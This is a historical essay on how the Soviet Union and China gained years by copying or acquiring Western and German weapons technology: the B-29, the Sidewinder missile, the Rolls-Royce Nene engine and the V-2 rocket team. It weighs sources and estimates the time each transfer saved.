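Ingenium writes that the Soviet air force had not expected a Soviet-designed long-range bomber to enter service until the early 1950s. If that forecast was right, copying saved roughly two to four years. The forecast could easily have been optimistic, since Samolet 64 was already late and its designers had no equivalent of the American electronics.

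Copying the B-29 saved less time in delivering atomic bombs. A Tu-4 first dropped one in a test on 18 October 1951, at least two years after the bomber became operational, so for much of that time the bomb was the bottleneck. Air & Space Forces Magazine claims that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons "for many years". That overstates the delay if a Soviet design would have been ready by 1952 or 1953.

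The Tu-4 could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight, and Soviet leaders recognised it as obsolete after jet fighters shot down American B-29s in the Korean War. By 1954 the Soviet air force was dismantling the fleet. Even so, the Tu-4 helped persuade the United States to spend heavily on air defences, including the Nike anti-aircraft missile.

### What Soviet industry learned from it

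American aviation historians consider the Tu-4 more important for what it taught Soviet industry than for its military use. Soviet designers had often produced good prototypes that the factories built badly, and the problem grew worse as aircraft became more complex. During the war, factories had made huge numbers of simple aircraft with largely unskilled labour. The Tu-4 required them to make new materials and electronics to close tolerances, and thousands of workers had to learn new skills. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space programme, later adopted Tupolev's system of holding senior officials responsible for each delivery.

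This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Most of what historians know about the project comes from Kerber, who wrote an admiring biography of Tupolev. Soviet industry would also have learned something from building Samolet 64, and perhaps more about designing an aircraft from scratch. Still, with the B-29 as the standard, when suppliers lobbied for their own products, Tupolev could point to the American part and insist that they match it.

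After copying the B-29, the Soviet Union went on to develop newer bombers rather than depend on old American designs. In November 1955 a Tu-16, a jet bomber from the same bureau, dropped a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

### The Sidewinder over the Taiwan Strait

Thirteen years after Tupolev first inspected the B-29, Soviet engineers received a Sidewinder, a missile that followed the heat of an enemy aircraft. A team at the US Navy's test station at China Lake, California, began developing the missile in about 1950, and it entered service in 1956.

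The United States put the Sidewinder at risk of capture by rushing it to Taiwan, an ally. In August 1958 Communist China began shelling islands held by Taiwan's Nationalist government, and its MiG-17 fighters could fly higher than Taiwan's older F-86s. According to The National Interest's *FACT*, American marines delivered 40 Sidewinders and fitted launching rails to 20 of the F-86s.

Most accounts say Taiwanese pilots first used Sidewinders in combat on 24 September, but Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, gives 22 September. The number of aircraft hit is also uncertain. The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* cites a Chinese-language report that six missiles brought down four MiGs, while The National Interest reports that the missiles brought down six.

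In the usual account, the Soviet Union got the Sidewinder after one hit a MiG-17 and failed to explode. The pilot flew home with the missile stuck in the fuselage, and Chinese engineers removed it and passed it to Moscow. A Russian technical account on Missilery.info includes this missile but says another had already fallen into a muddy rice field "in early 1958". That date can't be right, because Taiwan did not yet have any Sidewinders. The rice-field missile may still be real, since missiles that missed during the September fighting would have come down on the Chinese mainland.

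Smithsonian magazine's *Sidewinder* instead attributes the copy to stolen plans and says the copy even had the same part numbers as the original. Soviet engineers could have copied those numbers from markings on the captured parts, so the match doesn't prove that they had the plans. Both accounts may be partly true. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air attaché in Washington, was spying for the Soviet Union in those years and could have supplied documents. But the captured missiles alone explain most of what the Soviet engineers did, and according to the Russian account, having them sped up the work.

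### How the missile found its target

The Sidewinder's seeker, the part in its nose that tracked the target, detected infrared radiation from jet exhaust. Behind a glass dome, a spinning mirror reflected the radiation onto a small cell of lead sulphide, whose electrical resistance changes when infrared light falls on it. The cell's signal showed whether the heat source was off to one side, and the electronics tilted the mirror to keep it pointing at the source.

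The missile did not simply fly towards the heat, since that would have left it chasing the target from behind. It used proportional navigation, in which the missile turns according to how fast the direction of the target is changing:

missile's turning rate = *N* × turning rate of the line from missile to target

*N* is a fixed number, typically between 3 and 5. If the gap between the missile and the target is closing and the direction to the target stays constant, they are on course to collide. The missile therefore turned until the direction stopped changing. It did not need radar or measurements of the target's speed or distance.

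The designers also found a simple way to control the missile's roll without electronics. They fitted a small notched wheel to a hinged tab on each tail fin, and the airflow spun the wheel at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. When the missile began to roll, the wheel acted as a gyroscope and pushed the tab into the airflow, which slowed the roll.

Tom Amlie, who worked on the Sidewinder, said it had seven vacuum tubes and five moving parts in flight. A decade later a West German news agency counted perhaps two dozen moving parts. Either number is very small for a guided weapon. William McLean, who led the project, built the missile around a five-inch-diameter rocket that the Navy already used.

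That simplicity made the missile easier to copy. Nearly everything that guided it was inside the missile, so Soviet engineers did not need an American fighter or its radar to understand how it worked. A small team could study the whole design and check whether each part worked by putting a missile on a test rail. The design was also crude. A pilot had to fire the missile from behind a target that was not manoeuvring, and the seeker could follow the sun by mistake.

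### The K-13 and its Chinese version

The Soviet government gave the job of copying the Sidewinder to a design bureau led by Toropov, who had copied the B-29's gun system. His team did not have to reproduce every detail. Soviet industry could not match the American rocket propellant, so the team used a different one. They also could not copy the seeker directly, so two institutes competed to design a replacement based on it.

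The resulting missile, the K-13, was still very close to the original. It was 127 millimetres in diameter, which is exactly five inches. The improved production version weighed about 75 kilograms, compared with the Sidewinder's 70, and carried a much heavier warhead.

Soviet pilots first launched test missiles in March 1959, less than six months after the fighting over the Taiwan Strait, and factories began mass production in February 1960. The original K-13 entered service in 1960, according to the EurAsian Times, and in October of that year the government accepted the first MiG-21 designed to carry it. The longer-range version, the R-3S, formally entered service on 2 March 1962. The American lead therefore lasted about four years if measured to the original K-13, or nearly six if measured to the R-3S.

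No source estimates when the Soviet Union would have had such a missile without the captured ones. The Americans took about five years from the start of work to approval for production. If a Soviet team starting in late 1958 had taken as long, the captured missiles saved three to four years. The real figure could be lower, because reports of the fighting had already shown that a heat-seeking missile worked. It could be higher, because Toropov's bureau had been developing larger and more complicated missiles and might have continued.

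The engineer Gennadiy Sokolovskiy called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology" and said that it had changed how his colleagues approached the missiles that followed the K-13. Soviet designers went on to use its spinning tail wheels on other light missiles. They also learned to steer by controlling the force applied to the fins. This made a separate autopilot unnecessary, because at high speed the air pushes back harder, so the same force moves the fins less and the missile does not turn too sharply.

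The R-3S, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, performed about as well in combat as the original, but neither missile was very effective. Missilery.info reports that North Vietnamese pilots fired 46 R-3S missiles in 1966 and shot down 16 American aircraft, a success rate of 35 per cent. Early types of US Air Force Sidewinder hit about 16 per cent of the time in Vietnam. This comparison overstates the Soviet missile's performance, because the 35 per cent figure relies on North Vietnamese claims and the pilots often attacked laden bombers. Egyptian pilots used 13 missiles in 1968 to shoot down two Israeli aircraft.

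China had supplied the captured missiles, and in return the Soviet Union gave it the K-13's design and some finished examples. The Chinese version, the PL-2, became operational in 1967, according to The EurAsian Times. China had the American missile first but took about seven years longer than the Soviet Union to field a copy, even with Soviet drawings. China was still building up the guided-missile experience and the factories for making parts that the Soviet Union already had.

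### Did a stolen Sidewinder lead to the R-13M?

On 22 October 1967, KGB agent Manfred Ramminger, a West German fighter pilot and a Polish-born mechanic stole a Sidewinder from the Neuburg air base in West Germany. They took the missile away in a wheelbarrow and broke the rear window of their car to fit it in. Ramminger then dismantled it and sent the pieces to Moscow by air freight for $79.25, as TIME reported after the arrests. The parcel went astray and arrived ten days late.

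The EurAsian Times says this theft gave the Soviet Union a newer Sidewinder, from which it developed the R-13M, an improved missile that entered service in 1974. It describes the R-13M as almost an exact copy of the American AIM-9E, at least on the outside. The National Interest makes a similar claim. The timing gives the claim some support, because the Soviet government ordered work on the R-13M on 28 November 1967, a few weeks after the theft.

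The technical evidence is against it. The main improvement in the R-13M was a cooled seeker, which can detect fainter heat. *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder*, a reference history of the missile, describes the AIM-9E as a US Air Force version with an electrically cooled seeker. The R-13M used gas cooling, as the US Navy's AIM-9D did. West Germany's own cooled version entered service only in 1969. The missile at Neuburg was therefore most likely an AIM-9B, the type that Toropov had copied nine years earlier.

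The war in Vietnam is a better explanation. The New York Times' *How Spies Stole Allied Missile and Sent It to Soviet* (1968) quoted a Pentagon source as saying that many Sidewinders had malfunctioned there and that some had presumably fallen into enemy hands intact. Navy aircraft carried the gas-cooled version over North Vietnam, so Soviet engineers could have obtained it there. One senior officer told the newspaper that it was foolish to dismiss the theft, since the stolen missile was in perfect condition and most of those from Vietnam were probably damaged. An undamaged AIM-9B would have helped the Soviet Union measure the seeker's sensitivity and design decoys against it, but it could not have shown anyone how to build a cooled seeker.

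### Comparing the two copies

| | B-29 and Tu-4 | Sidewinder and K-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the work | About 105,000 parts and more than 900 factories and institutes | A small missile, with one design bureau in charge |
| Time to first flight or launch | 23 months from Stalin's order | Less than 6 months from capture |
| Time to first production | 20 months from Stalin's order | About 16 months from capture |
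| American lead, from service to service | 4 to 5 years | About 4 years to the first version |

The bomber was much more complicated than the missile, but it took only a few months longer to reach production. Stalin offset much of the added difficulty by assigning a large part of Soviet industry to the bomber and threatening the people in charge. The missile team had no such resources and had to find substitutes for an unfamiliar propellant and seeker. The time needed to copy a weapon therefore depends heavily on the resources a government commits to it, as well as on the number of parts.

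Soviet industry also learned different things from the two projects. Building the Tu-4 forced hundreds of suppliers to raise their standards, but the aircraft had little future because jets were replacing propeller-driven bombers. Studying the Sidewinder showed a smaller group of engineers a simpler way to design missiles, and they could keep improving their copy. Soviet factories made missiles of the K-13 family until about 1980, more than 25 years after the first Tu-4s were scrapped.

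## How Britain sold the engine behind the MiG-15

In September 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union. Britain delivered 25 Nenes, its most powerful type, and 30 smaller Derwents. Soviet factories copied the engines without a licence, and a copy powered the MiG-15, the fighter that surprised American pilots over Korea in 1950. A later British government estimated that the sale had cut Britain's lead in jet engines by about two years.

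### Why Soviet jets were underpowered

A turbojet compresses air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then leaves the engine as a jet. British and German inventors had built such engines before the war, but the Soviet Union had no working one in 1945, according to *Istoriya otechestvennoi aviapromyshlennosti* (Zasypkin, Kostyrchenko and colleagues, 2011), a history of the Russian aircraft industry. During the war the Soviet aviation ministry spent only 4 per cent of its funds on designing new technology, because the front needed huge numbers of aircraft of existing designs.

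Soviet factories began with two captured German engines and built more than 100 copies in a year. Each produced about 800 kilograms of thrust, meaning enough force to hold up that weight. This was too little for a first-rate fighter. A fully loaded MiG-15 weighed 4,800 kilograms, and the Soviet copy of the Nene gave it about 2,200 kilograms of thrust:

with one Nene copy: 2,200 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.46

with two German engines: 2 × 800 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.33

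The second figure is too favorable, because two German engines would also have made the aircraft heavier. Mass-producing jets with such weak engines made little sense. Only 581 of the 3,864 combat aircraft that Soviet factories built in 1948 were jets.

### The argument in London

Moscow ordered 20 engines in the spring of 1946 without first inquiring informally. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow warned that a refusal would harm relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. It also asked for the right to manufacture the engines and for examples of two British jet fighters.

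Britain was deep in debt, and Clement Attlee's government was willing to sell Royal Air Force (RAF) aircraft to any country that could pay. Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that Britain led the world in jet engines and could expect very profitable exports. The Air Ministry wasn't worried. Rolls-Royce was already working on much more powerful engines and was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any customer.

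Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviet Union might be making copies within three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" The head of the RAF was shocked that his squadrons, which still flew piston-engined aircraft, might have to fight Russian jets built with British technology. *Klimov* (Sukhanovsky, 2012), a biography of the Soviet engine designer Vladimir Klimov, describes the RAF head's reaction in its summary of the research in Engel's *Cold War at 30,000 feet*.

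The government withheld an export licence for several months on security grounds. Attlee then compromised, approving the engines but not the aircraft. He reasoned on 26 September that a refusal would only cause anxiety and suspicion. According to Hansard (1948), the official record of parliamentary debates, a junior minister later explained instead that refusing would have gone against the general export policy of the time.

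American officials protested after most of the engines had arrived. Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department, told the British ambassador that the sale was unwise and unnecessary, and hinted that another could damage relations between the United States and Britain. Britain banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948, two months after it had delivered the last of the 55.

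### What Britain tried to keep back

Ministers refused to sell the manufacturing rights. The government had taken the Nene off the secret list, so Rolls-Royce could publish its performance, but the drawings and production methods stayed secret. George Wigg, a Labour MP who defended the sale, said engineers had unanimously told him that the real secret was the "know-how", which the Russians could not get even from the engine itself (Hansard, 1953).

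Soviet officials wanted the licence more than the engines. Sukhanovsky says they first hoped to buy only three engines, and the British pressed them to take many more. When the Soviet officials described the plan to Stalin, he asked what kind of fool would sell his own secrets. They replied that the engines were no longer secret and that Britain had sold licences for them elsewhere.

The Soviet Union copied the engines anyway. British attempts to claim penalties failed, and in 1977 an MP asked what the Soviet Union owed Rolls-Royce for 100,000 pirated engines. The minister answered that the events predated the company, which had been refounded in 1971. The MP's number was probably too high for Soviet production alone, since Zasypkin and colleagues count about 10,000 copies of the Nene, 50,000 of an improved version and fewer than 2,000 of the Derwent.

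According to the same history, the Soviet Union bought only ten engines of each type. The British totals are more reliable because ministers repeatedly gave them to Parliament. Hansard (1948) records that the first permission, in September 1946, covered ten Nenes and a second, in March 1947, covered another 15, which probably explains the lower figure.

### From the Nene to the RD-45 and VK-1

The first engines reached Moscow at the end of 1946. A team under Klimov took them apart and completed the drawings in about two months. It used up six Nenes on drawings, materials analysis and long test runs, which was possible because there were plenty more.

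The Nene was a good engine to copy because its design was simple. Its compressor was a single wheel that flung air outwards, and it had nine separate combustion chambers and one turbine wheel. The German engines had axial compressors, which push air through several rows of blades, and designers found it hard to make the rows work together. Klimov also had experience with foreign engines. He had put French piston engines into Soviet production before the war, and had since worked on a copy of one of the German jets.

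When his engineers asked to improve parts of the Nene, Klimov told them to change nothing until they had learned from an exact copy. They still had to convert its dimensions from inches to millimetres. The arithmetic was easy, but they also had to choose how tightly each pair of parts should fit. Too loose a fit reduced the engine's performance, and too tight a fit made parts fail. On a later version, the factory cut the slots for the turbine blades slightly too wide, and the engine made an unpleasant high-pitched noise.

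The copy, called the RD-45, passed its acceptance tests on 30 and 31 December 1947, a year after the first delivery and well ahead of Bevin's forecast. The first MiG-15 flew on 30 December with an imported Nene. The government had ordered Artem Mikoyan's design bureau in March 1947 to build a fighter around the Nene, and the imported engines let the bureau develop it while Soviet factories were still learning to make the copy. With only a spy's drawings, Mikoyan would have had to wait for a Soviet-built engine before flying the fighter.

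Klimov had begun a more powerful engine, the VK-1, before the Nenes arrived. In mid-1946 he gave his designers a few magazine articles and a single photograph of a Nene in cross-section, and they set out to get a third more thrust. After studying the real engine they revised the design. The finished VK-1 produced 2,700 kilograms of thrust, against 2,270 for the best Nene:

2,700 ÷ 2,270 ≈ 1.19

A stationary engine's thrust is roughly the mass of air passing through it each second multiplied by the speed of the exhaust. Klimov let his engineers increase the airflow but forbade them to raise the combustion temperature. If the exhaust speed stayed the same, they needed about 19 per cent more air, and the VK-1 was indeed slightly larger than the RD-45. The VK-1 passed state tests in early 1949, and the government approved an improved MiG-15 with this engine in June 1950.

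### Turbine blades and the metal shavings

Sukhanovsky quotes Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot and Artem's nephew, as saying that the alloy of the turbine blades was the hardest part to copy. The blades had to withstand large forces at around 1,000 degrees. Rolls-Royce made them from Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that resists creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. A blade that creeps may scrape the engine casing or break. For their copy of the Derwent, Soviet metallurgists found an alloy that was as strong as Nimonic at high temperature but less resistant to creep.

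Soviet engineers could not fully tell from the finished blades how to make them, so they had to work out the melting, forging and heat treatment by trial. The VK-1 went into production in 1949 with a service life of 100 hours, and its makers did not guarantee 250 hours until 1952. Blades were probably not the only reason for the short service life, but the improvement shows that the factories kept learning long after the copy first ran.

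In a popular story, a Soviet visitor to the Rolls-Royce factory secretly collected metal shavings so that chemists in Moscow could identify the alloy. Workers at Klimov's plant said he dropped his handkerchief on the floor and picked up the shavings with it. Sukhanovsky calls this factory folklore with no basis. He also rejects Stepan Mikoyan's claim that Artem won the contract from the head of Rolls-Royce in a game of billiards.

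Even if someone did take shavings, they can't have mattered much. Soviet chemists soon had dozens of engines full of finished blades, which contained the same alloy and also showed the results of forging and heat treatment. At best, shavings would have let the analysis start a few months earlier. Hansard (1948) records that Britain also let two Soviet inspectors into the factory between March and October 1947 to check the engines' final assembly, testing and packing. According to Stepan Mikoyan, the British kept secret the workshops that made the alloy and shaped the blades.

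### The MiG-15 over Korea

The first factory built five MiG-15s in December 1948. Fighter squadrons had the aircraft by October 1949, and eight factories were making it in 1951. It appeared over Korea in November 1950 and was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C jet.

Only the American F-86 could match the MiG-15. The MiG-15 was better at high altitude and the F-86 lower down, but F-86 pilots were usually outnumbered. On a single flight, the F-86 pilot Robinson Risner counted more than 120 MiGs above him, when the United States had no more than 75 F-86s in all of Korea. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that the Soviet engine was a marked improvement on the Nene and better than any American jet engine then in use. British experts who examined captured parts that year confirmed that the engines were copies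 of the Nene, some of them developed to give more thrust (Hansard, 1951).

Mikoyan had designed the MiG-15 to attack bombers, and B-29s suffered badly. The journalist Hanson Baldwin wrote that when MiGs got past the escorting fighters, they shot down or damaged a B-29 nearly every time. On 23 October 1951, MiGs shot down three B-29s during a daylight raid on Namsi airfield, and the US Air Force soon switched the bombers to night raids.

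These results alarmed the Soviet air force commander, Marshal Zhigarev. Captured American airmen had said that their gunners could not follow the MiGs quickly enough to aim, and Zhigarev warned his government that the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, would be just as helpless against modern jets.

### How much time the sale saved

Some British critics said the sale had spared the Soviet Union 10 to 12 years of research. The official estimate was much lower. A.R.W. Low, a junior supply minister, told Parliament in 1953 that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946 and three years ahead or less by 1949. Some of that narrowing might have happened without the sale, because the Soviet Union was starting to spend heavily on jets.

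Defenders of the sale argued that Moscow would have got the technology anyway. Emanuel Shinwell, a minister at the time, thought it could have obtained the information from other sources. That was plausible, since French and American firms also held licences for the Nene. The Soviet Union had other options too. Sobolev and Khazanov's *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine* describes how German engine specialists arrived at a plant near Kuibyshev, on the Volga, in November 1946. Two Soviet designers, Mikulin and Lyulka, were working on axial engines.

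Another defence of the sale was that it had distracted the Soviet Union from axial engines, which turned out to have the better future. Low found no evidence for this. Mikulin and Lyulka kept working on axial engines, and under the Soviet plan, the British engines were a stage between the German copies and more powerful Soviet designs.

The next British engine, the Avon, suggests what Soviet designers could do without buying a British design. In the early 1950s Britain wanted to export the Comet airliner with the Avon, an axial engine. It planned to protect the engine from Soviet agents by having British technicians do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for the first 18 months, and by sending spare engines abroad only in British ships. American officials thought these precautions too weak. A series of crashes then grounded the Comet, and on May Day 1954 the Soviet Union flew large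 new bombers over Moscow. Their axial engines appeared to be far more powerful than the Avon.

The sale probably saved the Soviet Union two to three years. Sukhanovsky says that a new type of engine normally took five to seven years to develop. At that rate, if Klimov had continued from his photograph in mid-1946 without ever seeing a Nene, he would have had an engine between mid-1951 and mid-1953, instead of in early 1949. The earlier dates are more likely, because Mikulin's big axial engine was already powering a new Soviet bomber, the Tu-16, in 1952, and a good fighter engine is unlikely to have come much later. However, Mikulin may have benefited from what Soviet industry had learned about alloys by copying the Nene.

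Smithsonian magazine says the MiG-15 would have had no realistic chance of winning control of the air over Korea without a British engine. This is probably right for that war. A delay of two to three years would have put the first MiG-15 squadrons in service between October 1951 and October 1952. Large numbers would have taken longer, and the fighting ended in July 1953. American B-29s could have kept bombing by day against weaker fighters for at least another year, though Soviet designers would have caught up soon afterwards.

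## What German rocket engineers and other migrating experts carried with them

After Germany's defeat in 1945, engineers from its V-2 programme went to work for the United States, the Soviet Union and France. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile and could hit targets more than 200 miles away. Its engine produced up to 27 tons of thrust, when no Allied rocket engine had passed 1.5 tons. The three countries treated the engineers very differently, though their experience was similar. The Americans kept their group together for decades, and it built the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The Soviet Union sent most of its Germans home within about seven years and still launched the first satellite.

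### The team that went to the United States

Wernher von Braun, the V-2's technical director, and most of his senior colleagues chose to surrender to the Americans. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* quotes one engineer who said in April 1945 that they despised the French, were "mortally afraid" of the Soviets and did not think the British could afford them. American troops also removed about 100 V-2s and tons of documents before the Red Army took over the area.

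Operation Paperclip, a secret American intelligence programme, brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States between 1945 and 1959, including 127 engineers who had worked on the V-2. Some recruits had belonged to the Nazi Party or the SS, and the V-2 factory had used slave labour. The Army wanted the rocket team's expertise even though, according to Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*, the earliest American reports on the team accurately described its members' arrogance, dishonesty and ideology.

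The first seven German engineers arrived in the United States in September 1945. For nearly five years the team lived at Fort Bliss, an army base in Texas, and helped launch captured V-2s in New Mexico. In 1950 the Army moved the team to Huntsville, Alabama, where it designed the Redstone missile, which first flew in August 1953. A modified Redstone launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. The team joined the new space agency, NASA, in 1960 and developed the Saturn V moon rocket.

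These engineers had worked through years of failed tests together and knew each other's strengths, so they could divide up the work on a new rocket accordingly. Many stayed for the rest of their careers. Dieter Grau, for example, assembled V-2s in New Mexico in 1946, later won a NASA award for his work on the Apollo moon programme, and died in Huntsville in 2014 at 101.

### How Soviet engineers learned in Germany

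The Red Army found the V-2 factory mostly abandoned. Boris Chertok, a Soviet aerospace engineer who had arrived in Germany in April 1945, tried to lure specialists out of the American zone with good pay, food rations and a promise that they could stay in Germany. Few came. The most important was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's control system. Historians have suggested that he had left-wing views and did not want a minor place in von Braun's team, but Chertok thought Gröttrup and his wife mainly wanted to stay in their own country.

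Gröttrup took charge of hundreds of Germans who wrote up their wartime research, redrew the V-2 and restarted production. Chertok's *Rockets and People* describes how Soviet officials merged their research groups in Germany into a single institute, with Sergei Korolev as chief designer. By October 1946 the institute employed 733 Soviet specialists and at least 5,000 Germans. The Soviet engineers could watch the Germans assemble a rocket and ask them why a part had a particular shape. They probably learned more in these months than in all the years the Germans later worked in the Soviet Union.

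The Soviet engineers learned quickly because several of them had built rockets before. Korolev had led a rocket group in the early 1930s, and Valentin Glushko, later the main Soviet designer of rocket engines, had worked on more than 100 experimental engines. Then Stalin's purges sent both men to prison and set the field back by years. In 1945, Soviet engineers lacked both experience with large rockets and the plants to develop them. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a website on the history of Soviet and Russian spaceflight, the Soviet Union had hardly any equivalent of Germany's facilities.

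### The removal of October 1946 and Gorodomlya

On 13 May 1946 Stalin ordered all rocket work in Germany to move to the Soviet Union by the end of the year. Early on 22 October, soldiers woke the chosen specialists and told them to pack. Ninety-two trains carried more than 2,500 specialists and about 4,000 relatives. The specialists came from many fields, and only about 300 worked on rockets. When Gröttrup asked the minister responsible, Dmitry Ustinov, when they could go home, Ustinov joked that they could leave as soon as they could fly around the world in a rocket.

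Ninety-nine of the rocket specialists joined Korolev's institute near Moscow, and 23 joined Glushko's engine bureau. More than 70 others went to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake 200 miles north-west of Moscow. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Ustinov had created a branch of Korolev's institute there on 31 August 1946, almost two months before the trains left Germany, to employ the Germans while keeping them away from the institute's other work.

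The Germans gave their most useful help in the autumn of 1947, when the Soviet Union launched its first V-2s at the Kapustin Yar range. One of the first two rockets strayed 180 kilometres from its target. Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, two of the 13 German specialists present, did much to solve the problem. Each of the 13 received a bonus of 15,000 roubles, almost four months' pay for a German graduate engineer. A year later Soviet engineers launched the R-1, a copy of the V-2 made from Soviet parts, without any Germans at the range.

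Gröttrup's group also proposed its own rocket, the G-1, with a longer range than the V-2. Its warhead would separate in flight, so the rest of the rocket would not have to survive the heat of re-entry. Soviet reviewers liked the design, but nobody built it. Korolev was developing the R-2, which had the same feature, and he saw the Germans as competitors. In December 1948 Gröttrup told a visiting delegation that further work made no sense unless his group could do experiments.

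In 1949 the group designed the G-4 to carry a three-ton payload 3,000 kilometres. Kokonos and Johnson (2019), in *The Forgotten Rocketeers*, say that Soviet planners judged it superior to a competing Soviet design but did not build it either. By September 1950 Glushko had sent his Germans home, and most of those on the island left between December 1951 and November 1953. Soviet officials kept them away from important work for about a year and a half before releasing them, so that they would have little current information to give Western intelligence.

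### How much time the Germans saved

The Germans took about six and a half years to develop the V-2, from setting its specifications in 1936 to its first successful flight in October 1942. The Soviet Union needed three and a half years from Chertok's arrival in Germany to the first successful R-1 flight in October 1948. If Soviet engineers on their own would have taken as long as the Germans, the German experts and captured rockets together saved them about three years. The true figure could be lower, since everyone knew by 1945 that such a rocket worked, or higher, since the war had ruined much of Soviet industry. It is hard to separate the experts' contribution from that of the rockets, but the rockets alone would not have shown anyone how to correct the steering problem in 1947.

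Historians disagree about the German influence on later Soviet rockets. Chertok wrote that the R-7, the intercontinental missile that launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, bore no German "birth marks". Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, points out that Gröttrup's group had proposed a conical shape like the R-7's. That is weak evidence, because two teams working on the same aerodynamic problem could arrive at the same shape. In *The Germans and the Development of Rocket Engines in the USSR* (2002), Przybilski also argues that the engines of today's Soyuz rocket rest on basic German work. Some influence on engines is plausible, since Glushko's Germans helped him increase the thrust of the V-2 engine. However, Chertok had reason to play down foreign help, and Przybilski interviewed German veterans who had reason to exaggerate their contribution.

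Kokonos and Johnson think that German help made the space race competitive, and cite the Germans' high pay as a sign of their importance. But the pay reflects what Soviet officials expected from the Germans in 1946. The Germans' G-1 and G-4 designs were never built, which is better evidence of how little those officials depended on them later. Still, Sputnik was launched less than four months before Explorer 1, so even a small part of the three years could have decided which country was first, but only if the time saved on the R-1 carried over to the R-7. The R-7's date also depended on when the government approved the rocket and how much it spent on it.

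### The three hosts compared

France recruited a smaller group of several dozen V-2 engineers, and many of them worked at a laboratory it opened in 1946 at Vernon, in Normandy. France had less money than the other two countries and gave up plans for an enlarged V-2. The laboratory instead built Véronique, a research rocket that flew in the 1950s. French engineers trained there alongside the Germans. In November 1965 France put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket, Diamant. Heinz Bringer, one of the Germans, later designed the Viking engine, which powered the first European Ariane rocket in 1979.

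| Host | German rocket specialists | How long most of them stayed | Main rockets they worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 127 from the V-2 programme | The rest of their careers | Redstone, Saturn V |
| Soviet Union | About 300 | 4 to 7 years | V-2 and R-1, early engines |
| France | Several dozen | Many for decades | Véronique, Diamant, Ariane |

The United States had the best German team, von Braun's, but was not the quickest to build missiles. In 1953 it first flew the Redstone, which had a range of at most about 300 kilometres, while the Soviet Union was testing the R-5, which could fly 1,200. The United States had less reason to hurry, because its bombers could reach the Soviet Union from foreign bases, while the Soviet Tu-4 could reach American cities only on a one-way flight. The aircraft company Convair, not von Braun's team, developed the first American intercontinental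 missile, the Atlas.

The Germans helped most with a first rocket by teaching engineers who were ready to learn. Once Korolev's and Glushko's people could build the V-2 themselves, they no longer needed the Germans for it. Isolation then made the Germans less useful, since they could neither run tests nor learn from Soviet ones. Keeping a team for decades helped with later projects, such as the Saturn V and the Viking engine, which needed experience the engineers had gained since the war.

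### Qian Xuesen in the United States

Qian Xuesen had no comparable team to take with him. He came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1936 and joined a group of students experimenting with rockets. According to *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, a biography by Caltech's aerospace laboratories (GALCIT), he helped write the first document that used the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in 1943. As an adviser to the US Army Air Forces, he held the temporary rank of colonel and went to Germany to question rocket scientists, including von Braun.

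In 1950 the FBI accused Qian Xuesen of belonging to the Communist Party, which he denied, and he lost his security clearance. He packed eight crates and prepared to leave for China. Federal agents seized the crates and detained him for about two weeks. The government began to deport him, then kept him in the country because it decided he knew too much about military matters. An examination of his papers found no classified documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98; rocket scientist helped establish Jet Propulsion Laboratory*.

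Qian lived under surveillance for five years, without access to secret research. He taught at Caltech and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, a book on control systems. The US government lifted his travel ban on 4 August 1955, apparently in exchange for 11 captured American airmen, and he returned to China that October.

The delay made any secrets he remembered less valuable. In a 1998 briefing, the Defense Intelligence Agency claimed that he had worked on the American Titan missile and taken its technology to China. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Air Force awarded the first Titan contract only in October 1955, after he had left. He did take his training in aerodynamics, rocket propulsion and control, and his knowledge of how Americans organised large research projects, all of which was still useful after the five-year travel ban.

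### What Qian and the Soviet Union each gave China

In February 1956 Qian sent China's leaders a plan for an aviation and missile industry. They set up a missile research academy that October and made him its director. Erickson (2014), in *China's space development history*, credits him with securing money and staff, teaching key formulas to his subordinates and persuading the leadership to put missiles ahead of aircraft. His case for missiles was good because China's bombers could not reach Moscow or Washington.

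Qian's academy had very little experience. According to minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Protocol No. 1 of the Joint Meeting of the Delegations* (1957), Qian told Soviet officials on 11 September 1957 that it had 541 staff, about 400 of whom had left university that year or the year before. It had not finished building a high-speed wind tunnel. The Chinese government wanted missiles that could reach Japan or the Philippines. Qian hoped to solve the problem within three or four years and asked for Soviet help.

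The Soviet Union, which was also helping China's nuclear programme, had already sent two R-1s in December 1956. Chinese leaders were disappointed to find that the missiles were simple copies of the V-2. Under a new agreement in October 1957, Moscow supplied 11 longer-range R-2s, along with blueprints and about 100 experts. The last Soviet advisers left in August 1960, and on 5 November China launched its own copy of the R-2, the DF-1. German engineering thus reached China through Soviet missiles, independently of anything Qian had learned from von Braun.

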